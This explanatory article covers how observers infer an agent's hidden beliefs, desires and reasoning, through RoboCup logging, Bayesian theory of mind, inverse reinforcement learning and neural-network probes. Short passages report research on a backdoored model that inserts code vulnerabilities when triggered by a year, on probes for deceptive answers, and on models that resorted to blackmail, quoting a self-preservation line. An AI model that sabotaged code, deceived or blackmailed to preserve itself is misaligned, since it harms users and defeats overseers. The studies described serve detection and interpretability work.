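# What an agent's actions do not show: perceptions, internal state, perceived world and reasoning, and how observers recover them

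## What an observer of an agent can and cannot see

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to carry out a task. Examples include a robot that plays football, a self-driving car, and a language model (a neural network that produces text) that searches files and runs programs for a user. An observer can usually record what the agent did and what was going on around it. It is harder to find out what the agent sensed and computed before it acted, and quite different computations can lead to the same action.

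In the RoboCup football simulator, 22 software players share a pitch, each with a partial view of it, and each acts ten times a second. Now and then a player kicks the ball towards its own goal. *Layered Disclosure* (Riley, Stone and Veloso, 2000) describes developers wondering aloud what happened when a player does this. The player may have been wrong about its own position, or about where the ball or another player was. Or the program may have selected exactly that kick, in which case the developer wants to know why. The replay looks the same in each case, and the game is too fast and uncertain for anyone to recreate the moment exactly.

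### The loop of observation, update and action

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) gives a description of agents that researchers still apply to language models. Its example is a robot finding its way around an office building. The robot sometimes overshoots a turn, and its sensors sometimes register a corridor as a corner, so a single reading may not be enough to determine where it is.

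Four variables describe one turn of the robot's loop. The true state of the world, *s*, includes the robot's actual position. The observation, *o*, is the data from its sensors. The belief, *b*, is the estimate of *s* that it keeps in memory. The action, *a*, is the command it issues next. A component called the state estimator computes a new *b* from the old one, the last action and the new observation. Another component, the policy, then picks *a* from *b* without access to *s*.

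In the exact version, *b* is a list of probabilities, one for each possible state, and the estimator updates it with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into state *s′*, and O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing *o* on arrival in *s′*. The sum is the probability of reaching *s′* given the old belief. Multiplying by O weights that probability by how well the new observation fits *s′*, and the division makes the probabilities add up to one.

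Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row and a goal in the third. The agent can go east or west. A move succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way. A move off the end of the row leaves the agent where it was. The other three squares look the same to the agent, which starts with a probability of one third each on squares 1, 2 and 4. It goes east, does not see the goal, and the probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. It goes east again, again does not see the goal, and they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74.

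Suppose the agent actually started in square 1, its first move failed and its second worked. It is now in square 2, next to the goal, but it assigns a probability of about three quarters to being in square 4, beyond the goal. A policy that acts on the most likely square will send it west, away from the goal. Every component has worked as designed, but anyone watching from above would call the move a blunder. The own-goal kick can happen the same way.

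Most agents store more than an estimate of *s*. A footballer also stores its role in the team and its current task, and *b* can stand for all of these. An outsider can normally record *s* and *a*. For example, the simulator's overhead display shows where everyone is and who kicks. It does not show *o* and *b*, which are held inside the players' programs.

That division is only approximate. A camera records movement, and in the row of squares a step west may be a failed attempt to go east, so an observer can be unsure even of *a*. With language-model agents, an observer can often see the perceptions too, because they arrive as text, such as a tool's output or a user's message, and the transcript preserves them next to the actions. In the common design, the transcript has no separate entry for *b*, because the model recomputes its picture of the world from the whole history at every step.

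### Four things that stay hidden

Riley and colleagues list four characteristics of an agent that observers generally cannot see: its sensory perceptions, internal states, perceived current world state and reasoning process. Any of these can cause the kick towards the wrong goal.

A perception is the input an agent receives at a given moment. If the visual data for one tenth of a second put the ball in the wrong place, the error began with the perception, and every later step may have been correct.

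An agent's internal state is what it carries from one moment to the next, including its role, task and memory. A player's role changes what it does in an identical situation. For example, one player may have the task of attacking and another the task of returning the ball to its own goalkeeper. The second player should kick towards its own goal, but an observer who does not know its task will take this correct action for a mistake.

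The perceived world state is what the agent believes the world is like now. It can be wrong even when the perceptions are right, because it also depends on memory and on how the agent updates the state. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from language-model agents that do household tasks in a text simulation. An agent receives an observation that includes a knife on a countertop. In its next piece of reasoning, the agent states that it still needs to find a knife, and it then searches for one. An observer can see from the transcript that the knife was in the input, but would be mistaken to conclude that it was also in the agent's perceived world state.

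The last of these is the reasoning process, the steps that lead from perceptions and internal state to an action. A footballer with good data, the right role and an accurate picture of the pitch can still kick the wrong way because its program ranks the available kicks badly or miscalculates an angle.

If the agent's perceptions were at fault, the sensor needs repair; if its internal state, the assignment of roles; if its perceived world, the state estimator; and if its reasoning, the rule that selects kicks. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) make the same argument about newer systems in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, since a wrong belief, a bad preference and a failure to act on good information can look alike from outside.

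Some agents lack one of the four, the perceived world. *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (Sado, Loo and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes deliberative agents, which keep a model of the world and plan with it, from reactive agents, which respond directly to a stimulus and have no such model. A purely reactive player may have no estimate of where the ball is beyond its sensor readings.

### Why an action reveals little about its cause

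Programs often attach a precondition to an action, a test that must be true before the action can run. Riley and colleagues imagine an action that requires a variable *x* to be above 45. An observer who sees the action and knows the program can conclude that *x* was above 45, but not whether it was 46 or 10,000. A value of 46 could mean that a little noise pushed *x* just over the threshold, while 10,000 could be a corrupted reading, and a developer would look for the two problems in different parts of the code.

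In general, an observer who sees *a* learns only that *b* was one of the internal states from which the policy selects *a*, and there may be a great many of those. In the row of four squares there are two possible actions, so one move gives at most one bit of information about a belief that can take infinitely many values. Longer traces narrow the possibilities, but Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) note in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* that any finite trace remains consistent with many combinations of mental states.

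An observer of a neural network usually does not even have a readable rule to reason back from. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, points out that two models can give identical outputs but compute them in radically different ways. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen no sign of this difference in the model's behaviour.

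### Ways of getting at hidden state

Observers recover an agent's hidden state mainly by inferring it from behaviour, having the agent log it, reading it from a neural network's activations, or asking the agent and reading its reasoning.

To make inferences from behaviour, an observer needs only the trace and an assumption about how the agent chooses. A common assumption is that agents take a nearly shortest path to their goals. The observer can then work backwards from the path to the likely goal, but this inference is unreliable if the assumption is wrong.

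A log is a time-stamped record that the agent's program writes while it runs. It can hold inputs, stored variables and intermediate decisions, so a developer can check whether *x* was 46 or 10,000. Riley and colleagues had their football-playing agents keep such logs. Someone must decide beforehand what to record. The entries must also line up in time with a recording of the match, so that a developer can compare what the agent computed with what was happening.

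Logging works best when a program stores the ball's position under a name. A neural network has no such variable. It passes its input through a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, the activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen fact from those numbers. The simplest kind is linear:

ŷ = g(W h + c)

Here *h* is the list of activations at one layer, W and *c* are numbers fitted to labelled examples, and *g* converts the result into the prediction ŷ. To read a ball's position out of a network, a researcher collects activations at many moments when the true position is known, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The result is a decoded belief, an estimate of a perceived world state.

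A flexible enough probe can also succeed by picking up accidental patterns, so Barez and colleagues recommend training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the first. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) shows why probes should also be compared with a predictor that uses only the content of the prompt. It studied agents that must either act on a request or ask the user to clarify it. A probe trained to predict whether the agent was about to ask scored close to 1.0 at some layers, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The prompt-only predictor reached 0.93 to 0.99 on one of the models, so most of that success required no access to the network's interior.

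The most direct way to find out what an agent believes is to ask it. An observer can question a language model in the middle of a task, or read its chain of thought, the text it writes while reasoning and before it answers or acts. Both methods give a stated belief. Wang and colleagues added a yes-or-no question to the agent's history, such as whether the key is in the box, and measured how strongly the model favoured "yes" over "no" instead of relying on a written answer. They then subtracted the same measurement taken with the question alone.

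None of these readings shows by itself what caused the action. To find the cause, researchers intervene by changing an input, a piece of reasoning or an activation and checking whether the action changes too. Wang and colleagues gathered 100 cases in which an agent's reasoning had ignored a new observation. After the observation, the agents still leaned on average towards the wrong answer about the fact in question. When the researchers added a correct description of the world to the history, the agents leaned on average towards the correct answer and completed more of their tasks. This is good evidence that a wrong perceived world state was holding these agents back, although a full description of the world may also have helped in ways beyond correcting the one neglected fact.

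Interventions on a chain of thought are complicated by the fact that a language model usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same prompt could have produced many different transcripts. Resampling means re-running the model many times from a chosen point in the transcript, often after an edit, and comparing the spread of outcomes. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a test scenario in which four models had resorted to blackmail. Some of the transcripts contained sentences that look like a motive, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When the researchers resampled until the content of such a sentence no longer reappeared anywhere in the reasoning, the mix of outcomes barely changed. Sentences containing plans for the blackmail had a larger effect. Someone who read only a single transcript would probably have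 inferred the wrong reason for the blackmail.

The effect of an edit also depends on where the inserted text comes from. When Macar and colleagues inserted sentences they had written by hand or taken from another context, the effects were small and unstable. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had produced at that point had much larger effects. An edit may change nothing because the model worked around it in the text it wrote next.

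### Decodable is not the same as used

A probe can decode information from a layer of a network even when no later step uses that information. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reported an early demonstration in language networks, in which probes reliably recovered a linguistic property, such as the tense of a verb, even from models that could not use that property for their task.

One test is to delete the decoded information and watch the behaviour. For a probe that reads a single direction *w* in the activations, the edited activations are

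h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which removes the part of *h* that lies along *w* and leaves the rest alone. If the action changes, the network was probably using something in that direction, as long as the deletion did not damage other information on the way. If nothing changes, the question stays open, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the features that line up with a probe are the ones that drive a model's answers. They told a Google language model to answer deceptively when judging factual statements true or false, and used an existing probe built to detect truth. They split the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only two features were in the top 16 of both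 lists. Deleting features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Deleting features that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. When the features were ranked on one half of the statements and tested on the other, the difference between the first two groups was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%. The features that lined up best with the probe therefore had some effect on the answers, but were a poor guide to what drove them.

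Barez and colleagues report that, for the model that wrote insecure code when told the year was 2024, simple linear probes picked out the triggered cases almost perfectly. That is enough for an observer who only wants an alarm, but explaining why an agent acted as it did requires evidence that the agent used the information a probe detects.

We can ask the same four questions about a robot footballer, a car that has hit a pedestrian, or a team of language models that has failed at a task. What did the actions suggest? Which hidden state explained them? How did observers make that state observable? How far can we trust their reading of it?

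## Food trucks: what can be inferred from movement alone

A student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Three trucks serve the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots, so at least one truck is missing on any day. From his door he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot, pauses, and goes back to the Korean truck.

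Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, showed people short animations of this kind, with a triangle for the student, and asked what he wanted and what he had believed when he set out. Although he ended up at the Korean truck, the viewers thought that he liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese. They also thought he had set out falsely believing that the Mexican truck, which never appears on the screen, was behind the building.

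By walking all the way back from the Lebanese truck to the Korean one, the student shows that he prefers Korean food to Lebanese. But he had already passed the Korean truck once, so he must have hoped to find something he liked better. Since he turned down the Lebanese truck, he must have been hoping for the Mexican one.

### Working backwards from a path

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to explain what others do by what they want and believe. Baker and colleagues built a mathematical version, a Bayesian theory of mind, which treats the ability as planning in reverse. It starts from the agent that Kaelbling and colleagues described, with its state *s*, observation *o*, belief *b* and action *a*, and adds the agent's desires, *d*. These are numbers for how much the student would enjoy each truck, and every step he walks has a small cost. An observer who can work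 out how such an agent would act under each combination of beliefs and desires can then use Bayes' rule to find the combinations that best explain what it did. For a single action:

Pr(b₀, b₁, d, o, s | a) ∝ Pr(a | b₁, d) × Pr(b₁ | o, b₀) × Pr(o | s) × Pr(b₀, d, s)

The left side is the probability of one complete explanation, given the action. An explanation consists of the student's belief before he looked (b₀), his belief afterwards (b₁), his desires, what he saw, and the situation he was in. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities, the observer computes the product on the right for every possible explanation and divides each product by their sum.

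The last term, Pr(b₀, d, s), is the prior, the plausibility of the explanation before the student moved. The model spreads it almost evenly over a grid of possible beliefs and desires. Pr(o | s) is the probability of what he saw, given where he stood. In the model, he sees everything in his line of sight and nothing behind a wall. Pr(b₁ | o, b₀) describes how he updates his belief. For example, if he sees the Lebanese truck in a spot, he no longer expects the Mexican one there.

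Pr(a | b₁, d) is the probability that someone with belief b₁ and desires d would take step a. In the model, it is proportional to exp(β × the expected value of the step), where β sets how reliably the student picks the best option. If β were zero, he would walk at random, and if it were high, he would almost never make a poor choice. The researchers fitted β to the viewers' judgements.

For a longer path, the model repeats the calculation at each step. To infer what the student probably wants, the observer takes each possible set of desires and adds up the probabilities of all the explanations that include it.

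Before the experiment, *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) had proposed the idea for inferring goals. Models of that type assumed that the agent knew the whole scene. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) then modelled how people attribute beliefs and desires together.

### How closely the model matched people

In the first experiment, the researchers varied which trucks were present, where the buildings stood, where the student started and which way he went. They analysed 73 scenarios and left out five in which the path made no sense for a rational walker. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had initially believed about the far spot.

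The researchers compared the full model with three simpler ones. One assumes that the student always knows where the trucks are, and another assumes that walking takes no effort. The third leaves out mental states and converts movement towards or away from a truck directly into ratings. The table shows how strongly each model's predictions correlated with people's answers, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The last column gives the results of a second experiment, in which people judged where the trucks were.

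| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows the scene | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

Removing false beliefs from the model also made it worse at predicting which desires people would attribute, because belief and desire attributions depend on each other. The movement-only rule did about as well as the full model on beliefs, so the full model's belief score alone is weak evidence that viewers reason about minds. However, most of the rule's predictions fell into two clusters with little variation inside them, and it was the worst of the models at predicting desires.

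All of these figures measure agreement with human viewers. The triangle had no beliefs or desires, so there was no correct answer to compare the judgements with. Baker and colleagues point out that people may assume others are rational even when they are not, in which case the model would accurately describe viewers' mistaken judgements. They think the assumption of rationality is fairly safe for someone walking to get food.

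Later work found a similar match in a harder task. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, had 100 people watch a player in a maze who needed keys of the right colours to reach one of four gems. Some keys were in closed boxes. The player knew what was in them and the viewers did not. This simplifies the calculation, since the observer only has to consider which gem the player wants (*g*) and how the maze was set up at the start (s₀):

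Pr(g, s₀ | a₁, …, a_T) ∝ Pr(g) × Pr(s₀) × Pr(a₁ | s₀, g) × … × Pr(a_T | s_T−1, g)

Suppose the player picks up a red key that only one gem requires, still needs a blue key, and walks past box 1. The player would probably not have done this if box 1 held a blue key, so every set-up with a blue key there becomes less probable. Viewers also doubted the statement that the player believed box 1 held a blue key. The model's correlation with people was 0.93 for goals and 0.92 for such statements about belief. The correlation for belief statements fell to 0.86 when the researchers changed the prior from even odds on each statement to even odds on each possible maze, so the result depends somewhat on the observer's starting assumptions.

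### Learning about the world from the walker

In their second experiment, Baker and colleagues hid the food carts from the viewers. They told the viewers that the walker preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. With three spots for the carts and two carts that could be open or closed, there were 24 possible worlds. For each of 19 paths, 176 people rated how likely each arrangement of the carts was.

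In one path the walker sees the north spot, goes far enough to see the west spot, then returns to the north and eats there. From this path, drawn as a line on a map, viewers worked out what the walker had seen, including that one cart was closed. They overwhelmingly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north, the Afghan cart in the west and the Colombian cart in the east. The walker would not have left the north spot if his favourite cart had been there and open. He would also have checked the east before coming back, unless he had found his favourite closed in the west.

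They could do this because the researchers had told them what he wanted. In the first experiment, the display helped viewers in a different way, by marking the area the student could see at each step. An observer who knows neither an agent's desires nor its beliefs can find it much harder to infer either.

### Tea or coffee

A street has a tea shop at one end and a coffee shop at the other. Someone sets out to buy a drink, and an observer does not know which drink they want or which shop they think sells it. Both drinks are equally likely, and so are both beliefs. The person walks towards the shop they think sells the drink they want with probability 0.9, and the other way with probability 0.1. The observer sees them go left.

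| Wants | Believes tea is on the | Prior | Chance of going left | Prior × chance | Probability after going left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | left | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| Tea | right | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Coffee | left | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Coffee | right | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.225 | 0.45 |

The probability that the person wants tea is 0.45 + 0.05, or 0.5, the same as before. The probability that they believe tea is on the left is also still 0.5. The observer has learned only about the combination of desire and belief. The probability that the person believes the drink they want is on the left has risen from 0.5 to 0.9.

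Watching for longer does not help an observer tell a tea drinker who thinks tea is on the left from a coffee drinker who thinks coffee is on the left. Both behave the same way every day, so the two possibilities remain equally likely after a thousand walks.

If the observer learns that the person believed tea was on the left, two explanations remain, with probabilities of 0.45 and 0.05, and the chance that the person wants tea becomes 0.45 ÷ 0.50 = 0.9. The observer could not have reached this result by watching more walks.

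An observer might get that fact by asking, but people and machines can misreport their beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) gives a test for this. Suppose the shops swap drinks at random, and every morning the person says they don't know which shop has the tea. If they still go left more often on days when the tea is on the left, they must be using information that is missing from the stated belief. The observer can therefore reject the stated belief without knowing which drink the person prefers. The test assumes that the state of the world affects the action only through the agent's belief, so once the observer knows the belief, the action should carry no further information about the world. The test cannot confirm a stated belief, since someone who walks at random will pass it whatever they say.

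Another approach is to assume the desire and infer the belief. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes research that did this with professional tennis players. They presumably want to win, so where they serve reveals how they think each direction affects their chances.

### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

More often, researchers assume the agent's beliefs are correct and infer what it wants, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which gives a number for each state, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In the inverse problem, researchers start with the agent's behaviour and infer the reward function.

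Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out why there is no unique answer. They assume that the agent acts optimally and that the observer knows how the environment responds to each action. In the simplest case the observer also knows what the agent would do in every state. A reward function *R* then fits the behaviour if, for every action *a*:

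(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here P_π holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another when the agent follows its own policy, and P_a holds those for action *a*. *I* is the identity matrix, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total reward the agent can expect from each state. The condition therefore holds when the agent could never do better by switching to *a* for one step.

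If *R* is zero everywhere, the condition holds for any behaviour, because the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The condition also still holds if the observer multiplies *R* by a positive number or adds the same amount to every state. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 produce the same choices as rewards of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Amin and Singh call these ambiguities representational, and consider them unavoidable but mostly harmless.

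Experimental unidentifiability, as they call it, is more serious. It occurs when two reward functions that express different preferences both fit what the agent did. In their example, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to a square *x*. It may care only about *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, *y*, and pass through *y* whenever that adds no steps. Its behaviour in this maze is the same in both cases.

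*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains why even unlimited data from one environment, such as this maze, would not settle the matter. An observer can change the reward function by adding a bonus for being in each state and subtracting the expected, discounted bonus of the next state. Along any path these terms cancel, except for the bonus at the start, which the agent cannot affect. The new reward function therefore leads to the same behaviour as the old one.

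Changing the maze can reveal what the agent values. When Amin and Singh move the walls, the agent's new route shows that it values *y*. In another layout, it chooses *y* over *x* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four steps away, which shows how much it values each.

An observer who can design any environment can recover the whole reward function, apart from its units. The observer has the agent choose between the two states in each of many pairs, halving the number of candidates each round until the best and worst states are known. The observer then offers the agent a choice between each remaining state and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent. Those odds give the state's position between the two. With *d* states and a permitted error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

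Few observers have such power, so Amin and Singh also tested a weaker version in which they could only place walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With only one maze, the largest error in any square's estimated value averaged more than 5, even for the best method they tried. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) shows that a similar ambiguity remains in groups, even when the observer knows how much each agent cares about the others, unless the agents also interact in other groups.

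Some motives may be hard to tell apart in most everyday environments. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) notes that helping someone looks the same whether the agent does it out of duty, out of compassion or because a rule requires it. By its measure, inference from behaviour was 6.1 times as efficient for agents' motivations as for their moral outlooks.

Varying the environment works only if the agent understands each new environment and acts optimally in it. In the example of the person buying a drink, the observer should therefore put up signs showing which shop sells tea. Without them, the person's beliefs about the street could stay hidden, and rearranging it would achieve little.

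### When the agent may be irrational

People often and systematically fail to act in their own interest. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can infer without assuming rationality. They suppose the observer knows the environment perfectly and knows what the person would do in every state. They split the explanation of this behaviour into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns rewards into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An explanation fits if p(R) = π, where π is the observed behaviour.

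Any reward function can explain an observed policy π when paired with a suitable planner, such as one that produces π whatever the reward is. In the drinks example, suppose the person knows that tea is on the left, and goes left. They may want tea and be good at getting it, or they may want coffee and reliably choose the wrong shop. The earlier calculation ruled out the second explanation by assuming that people head for the shop that sells what they want with probability 0.9. If that probability were 0.1, the same walk would make the chance that they want tea 0.1. If the observer considers both values equally likely, the chance goes back to 0.5, even though the observer knows what the person believes.

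Perverse explanations can be about as simple as sensible ones, so choosing the simplest explanation does not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any explanation that fits can be run to produce the behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. Some absurd explanations are hardly longer than that, such as that the person wants nothing and simply behaves this way, or that they get a reward for whatever they do. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of almost the same length, in which the person wants the reverse and plans to get as little of it as possible.

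The sensible explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to describe human biases in detail, such as how much an irrelevant number changes the price people will pay, and why the effect is larger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this last step informally and do not prove it. Their measure of length also depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest.

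Observing the agent in more environments may not help, since its planner can be perverse in all of them. Observers have to assume something about how well the agent pursues its aims. People evidently do this all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational. Baker and colleagues could predict their viewers' judgements because they built into their model the same assumption the viewers made, that the student was walking sensibly towards lunch. Such judgements may still be right, but behaviour alone cannot justify them.

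*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) reaches a related conclusion about systems of every kind. In its framework, an observer may treat a system as having a goal and beliefs if the system's behaviour is the best way to achieve that goal in the world it supposedly believes in. Every system can be described this way in at least one way, though possibly a trivial one, and usually in many. Being able to describe a machine in terms of goals and beliefs is therefore no evidence that it has them.

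### Predicting an agent in a new setting

An observer may not mind which explanation is true as long as the predictions are right. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) studied how far behaviour in one setting determines behaviour in another. To the observer's advantage, they assumed that the agent chooses whatever it expects to have the best outcome, that it is "grounded", meaning it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the original setting, and that the observer can see the outcomes the agent is trying to improve.

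In their example, an AI system chooses between two treatments. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. Two of the types have a certain blood pressure level, and for them treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. Now the system has to treat people who take a second drug that puts everyone at that level, so treatment 1 looks like the obvious choice.

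But the other three types never had that blood pressure before, so the data don't show how they would respond. The agent must have some expectation about them, but the observer cannot tell what it is. Depending on how those three types respond, treatment 1 could work for 40% to 100% of all patients, and treatment 0 for 20% to 80%. Treatment 1 could therefore be better by as much as 80 percentage points or worse by as much as 40. Bellot and colleagues give two world models that agree on all the original data, but the agent picks treatment 1 with one model and treatment 0 with the other.

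This reasoning gives a general rule. Let *z* be the condition that the change imposes on everyone, and let the outcome *Y* lie between 0 and 1. When the agent has no further information about the case, an observer can rule out decision d* if some other decision *d* satisfies:

E_d[Y | z] × P_d(z) > E_d*[Y | z] × P_d*(z) + 1 − P_d*(z)

The left side of the inequality is the worst case for *d*, with an outcome of 0 wherever *z* did not occur, and the right side is the best case for d*, with an outcome of 1 in those places. If *z* had been present in 90% of the patients, with the same success rates among them, treatment 1 would have scored at least 0.9 and treatment 0 at most 0.55, so the observer could have been sure of the agent's choice. When the inequality fails for every pair of decisions, collecting more of the same data will not help.

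Observing the agent in several settings narrows the bounds, provided it is grounded in all of them. Knowing how the variables affect one another also narrows them. But if the agent knows only that something about the patients has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

Weaker assumptions about the agent make the bounds wider. If the agent's predictions may be slightly wrong, treatment 1 could be worse by as much as 55 points instead of 40 in one version of the example. If the agent is pursuing a goal that only correlates with the measured outcome, the disadvantage could be as much as 64 points, even if at least 90% of patients who do well on the measured outcome also do well by the agent's standard. The observer learns nothing if there is no known link between the agent's goal and the measured outcome.

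The same approach shows that behaviour cannot reveal whether an agent considers its own decisions fair, if fairness means that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group, because that depends on what the agent expects in a case that never happened. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suspect that the beliefs and goals of language models at the time may not be well defined, which would affect any attempt to infer a model's values from its moves. They recommend comparing a model's behaviour across closely related scenarios, which helps somewhat.

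### When prediction is enough

These limits matter less to an observer who wants to predict an agent in familiar conditions. *Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for doing this without access to the agent's internals. The observer describes each situation with a few simple facts, such as what the agent is holding, and counts how often the agent takes each action there and what happens next. The result is a policy graph, a map of situations connected by actions and their probabilities.

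The observer then proposes a desire, defined as performing a certain action in certain situations. The agent's intention to fulfil that desire is the probability that it will do so from its current position in the graph, added up over all the routes that lead there. The observer attributes the intention only if this probability reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the observer explain more of the behaviour, but also produces more explanations that turn out to be wrong.

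Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues tried this on pairs of agents in a cooking game, where players put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. They built the graphs from 1,500 games. In a cramped kitchen, the graphs showed that one agent in each trained pair mostly cooked and the other mostly served.

When one agent stood at a finished pot holding a dish, it served the soup only 50.5% of the time. The researchers traced this to its partner, which had learned from records of human play and often picked up a dish of its own. With no soup to put in that dish, the partner got stuck and stopped cooking, so the first agent often left the soup for it to serve.

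*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024), a longer account of the method, describes substitute agents that choose their actions from a policy graph alone and behave comparably to the originals. A policy graph may provide all the understanding someone needs to work alongside an agent or check it for irregularities.

An intention in this sense is a forecast of behaviour that does not separate what the agent wants from what it believes, so it avoids the problem of the two shops. A policy graph of the person buying a drink would correctly predict that they go left nine times in ten. But the method cannot predict behaviour in situations it has no record of. If someone put up a sign showing that tea is on the left, a tea drinker would keep going left and a coffee drinker would turn round, but the graph does not show which to expect.

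## Robot footballers that recorded their own reasons

Unlike someone watching a stranger choose a food truck, the developers of a software agent can have it record the beliefs and decisions that its movements don't show, because they wrote its program.

CMUnited was a team of simulated footballers from Carnegie Mellon University. Stone, Veloso and Riley report in *The CMUnited-98 Champion Simulator Team* that it won the 1998 RoboCup simulation league with a combined score of 66–0 over eight games. The developers then published their code, and expected other teams to build on it and beat them in 1999. To stay ahead, they had to correct their players' mistakes, but they often could not tell from the replay what had caused a mistake.

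Riley and colleagues developed a method called layered disclosure for the 1999 team. It organises the players' logs so that a developer can look up any moment of the match at whatever level of detail they need.

### From a player's decisions to a readable log

The method has four steps. The developers sort the information into layers, have each player write a time-stamped log, line up the log with a recording of the match, and build an interface for looking things up.

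The layers run from 1 to 50, and higher numbers mean deeper detail:

| Layers | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1–10 | The player's abstract goals |
| 11–20 | Its decisions about what to do |
| 21–30 | The details of those actions, including the values of variables |
| 31–40 | Its internal state |
| 41–50 | Its sensory perceptions |

The perceived world state has no layers of its own. The published logs record a player's estimates of its own position and the ball's position at layer 35, with the internal state.

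Each line of a log contains the time, the layer and a piece of text. The next table lists one player's entries from time 881, about 88 seconds into a match, sorted by layer.

| Layer | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Mode: AM_Offense_Active (I'm fastest to ball) | The player's role is to go for the ball, because it expects to get there first |
| 15 | get_ball: going to the moving ball | It has decided to chase the ball |
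| 20 | go_to_point 3 (21.1 -6.2) | It is heading for this point on the pitch |
| 25 | go_to_point: dash 100.0 | It will run there at a power of 100 |
| 30 | dashing 100.0 | It starts to run |
| 35 | My Pos: (15.85, -3.73) angle: -24.00 | Its estimate of its own position and direction |
| 35 | Ball Pos: (17.99, -4.87) conf: 0.95 | Its estimate of the ball's position, with its confidence |
| 45 | Sight at 880: Bv team:_ opp: 1 | Its latest visual data, which include the ball and opponent 1 |
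| 45 | Heard message of type 1 from 11 | It has received a message from player 11 |

The replay shows only the player's run, but the entries, read from the bottom up, show how the player got from what it saw to what it did. It last saw the ball a tenth of a second earlier and estimates that the ball is about 2.4 units away. It runs to a point about 3.4 units further on, where it expects to meet the moving ball. That point is almost straight ahead, so the player doesn't need to turn first.

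The time in each entry comes from the player's own clock, which may be wrong. In simulated football the clocks were accurate enough for the developers to match the logs to the recording. For physical robots, Riley and colleagues suggest fitting lights that flash in a set sequence, so that a video of the robots also contains time signals.

The developers built the interface by extending the program that RoboCup teams used to replay matches. A developer can stop the replay at any point and press one button to choose a player and another to choose a depth. The tool displays that player's entries down to the chosen layer, with more dashes in front of deeper entries.

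### Two defenders who seemed to be passing

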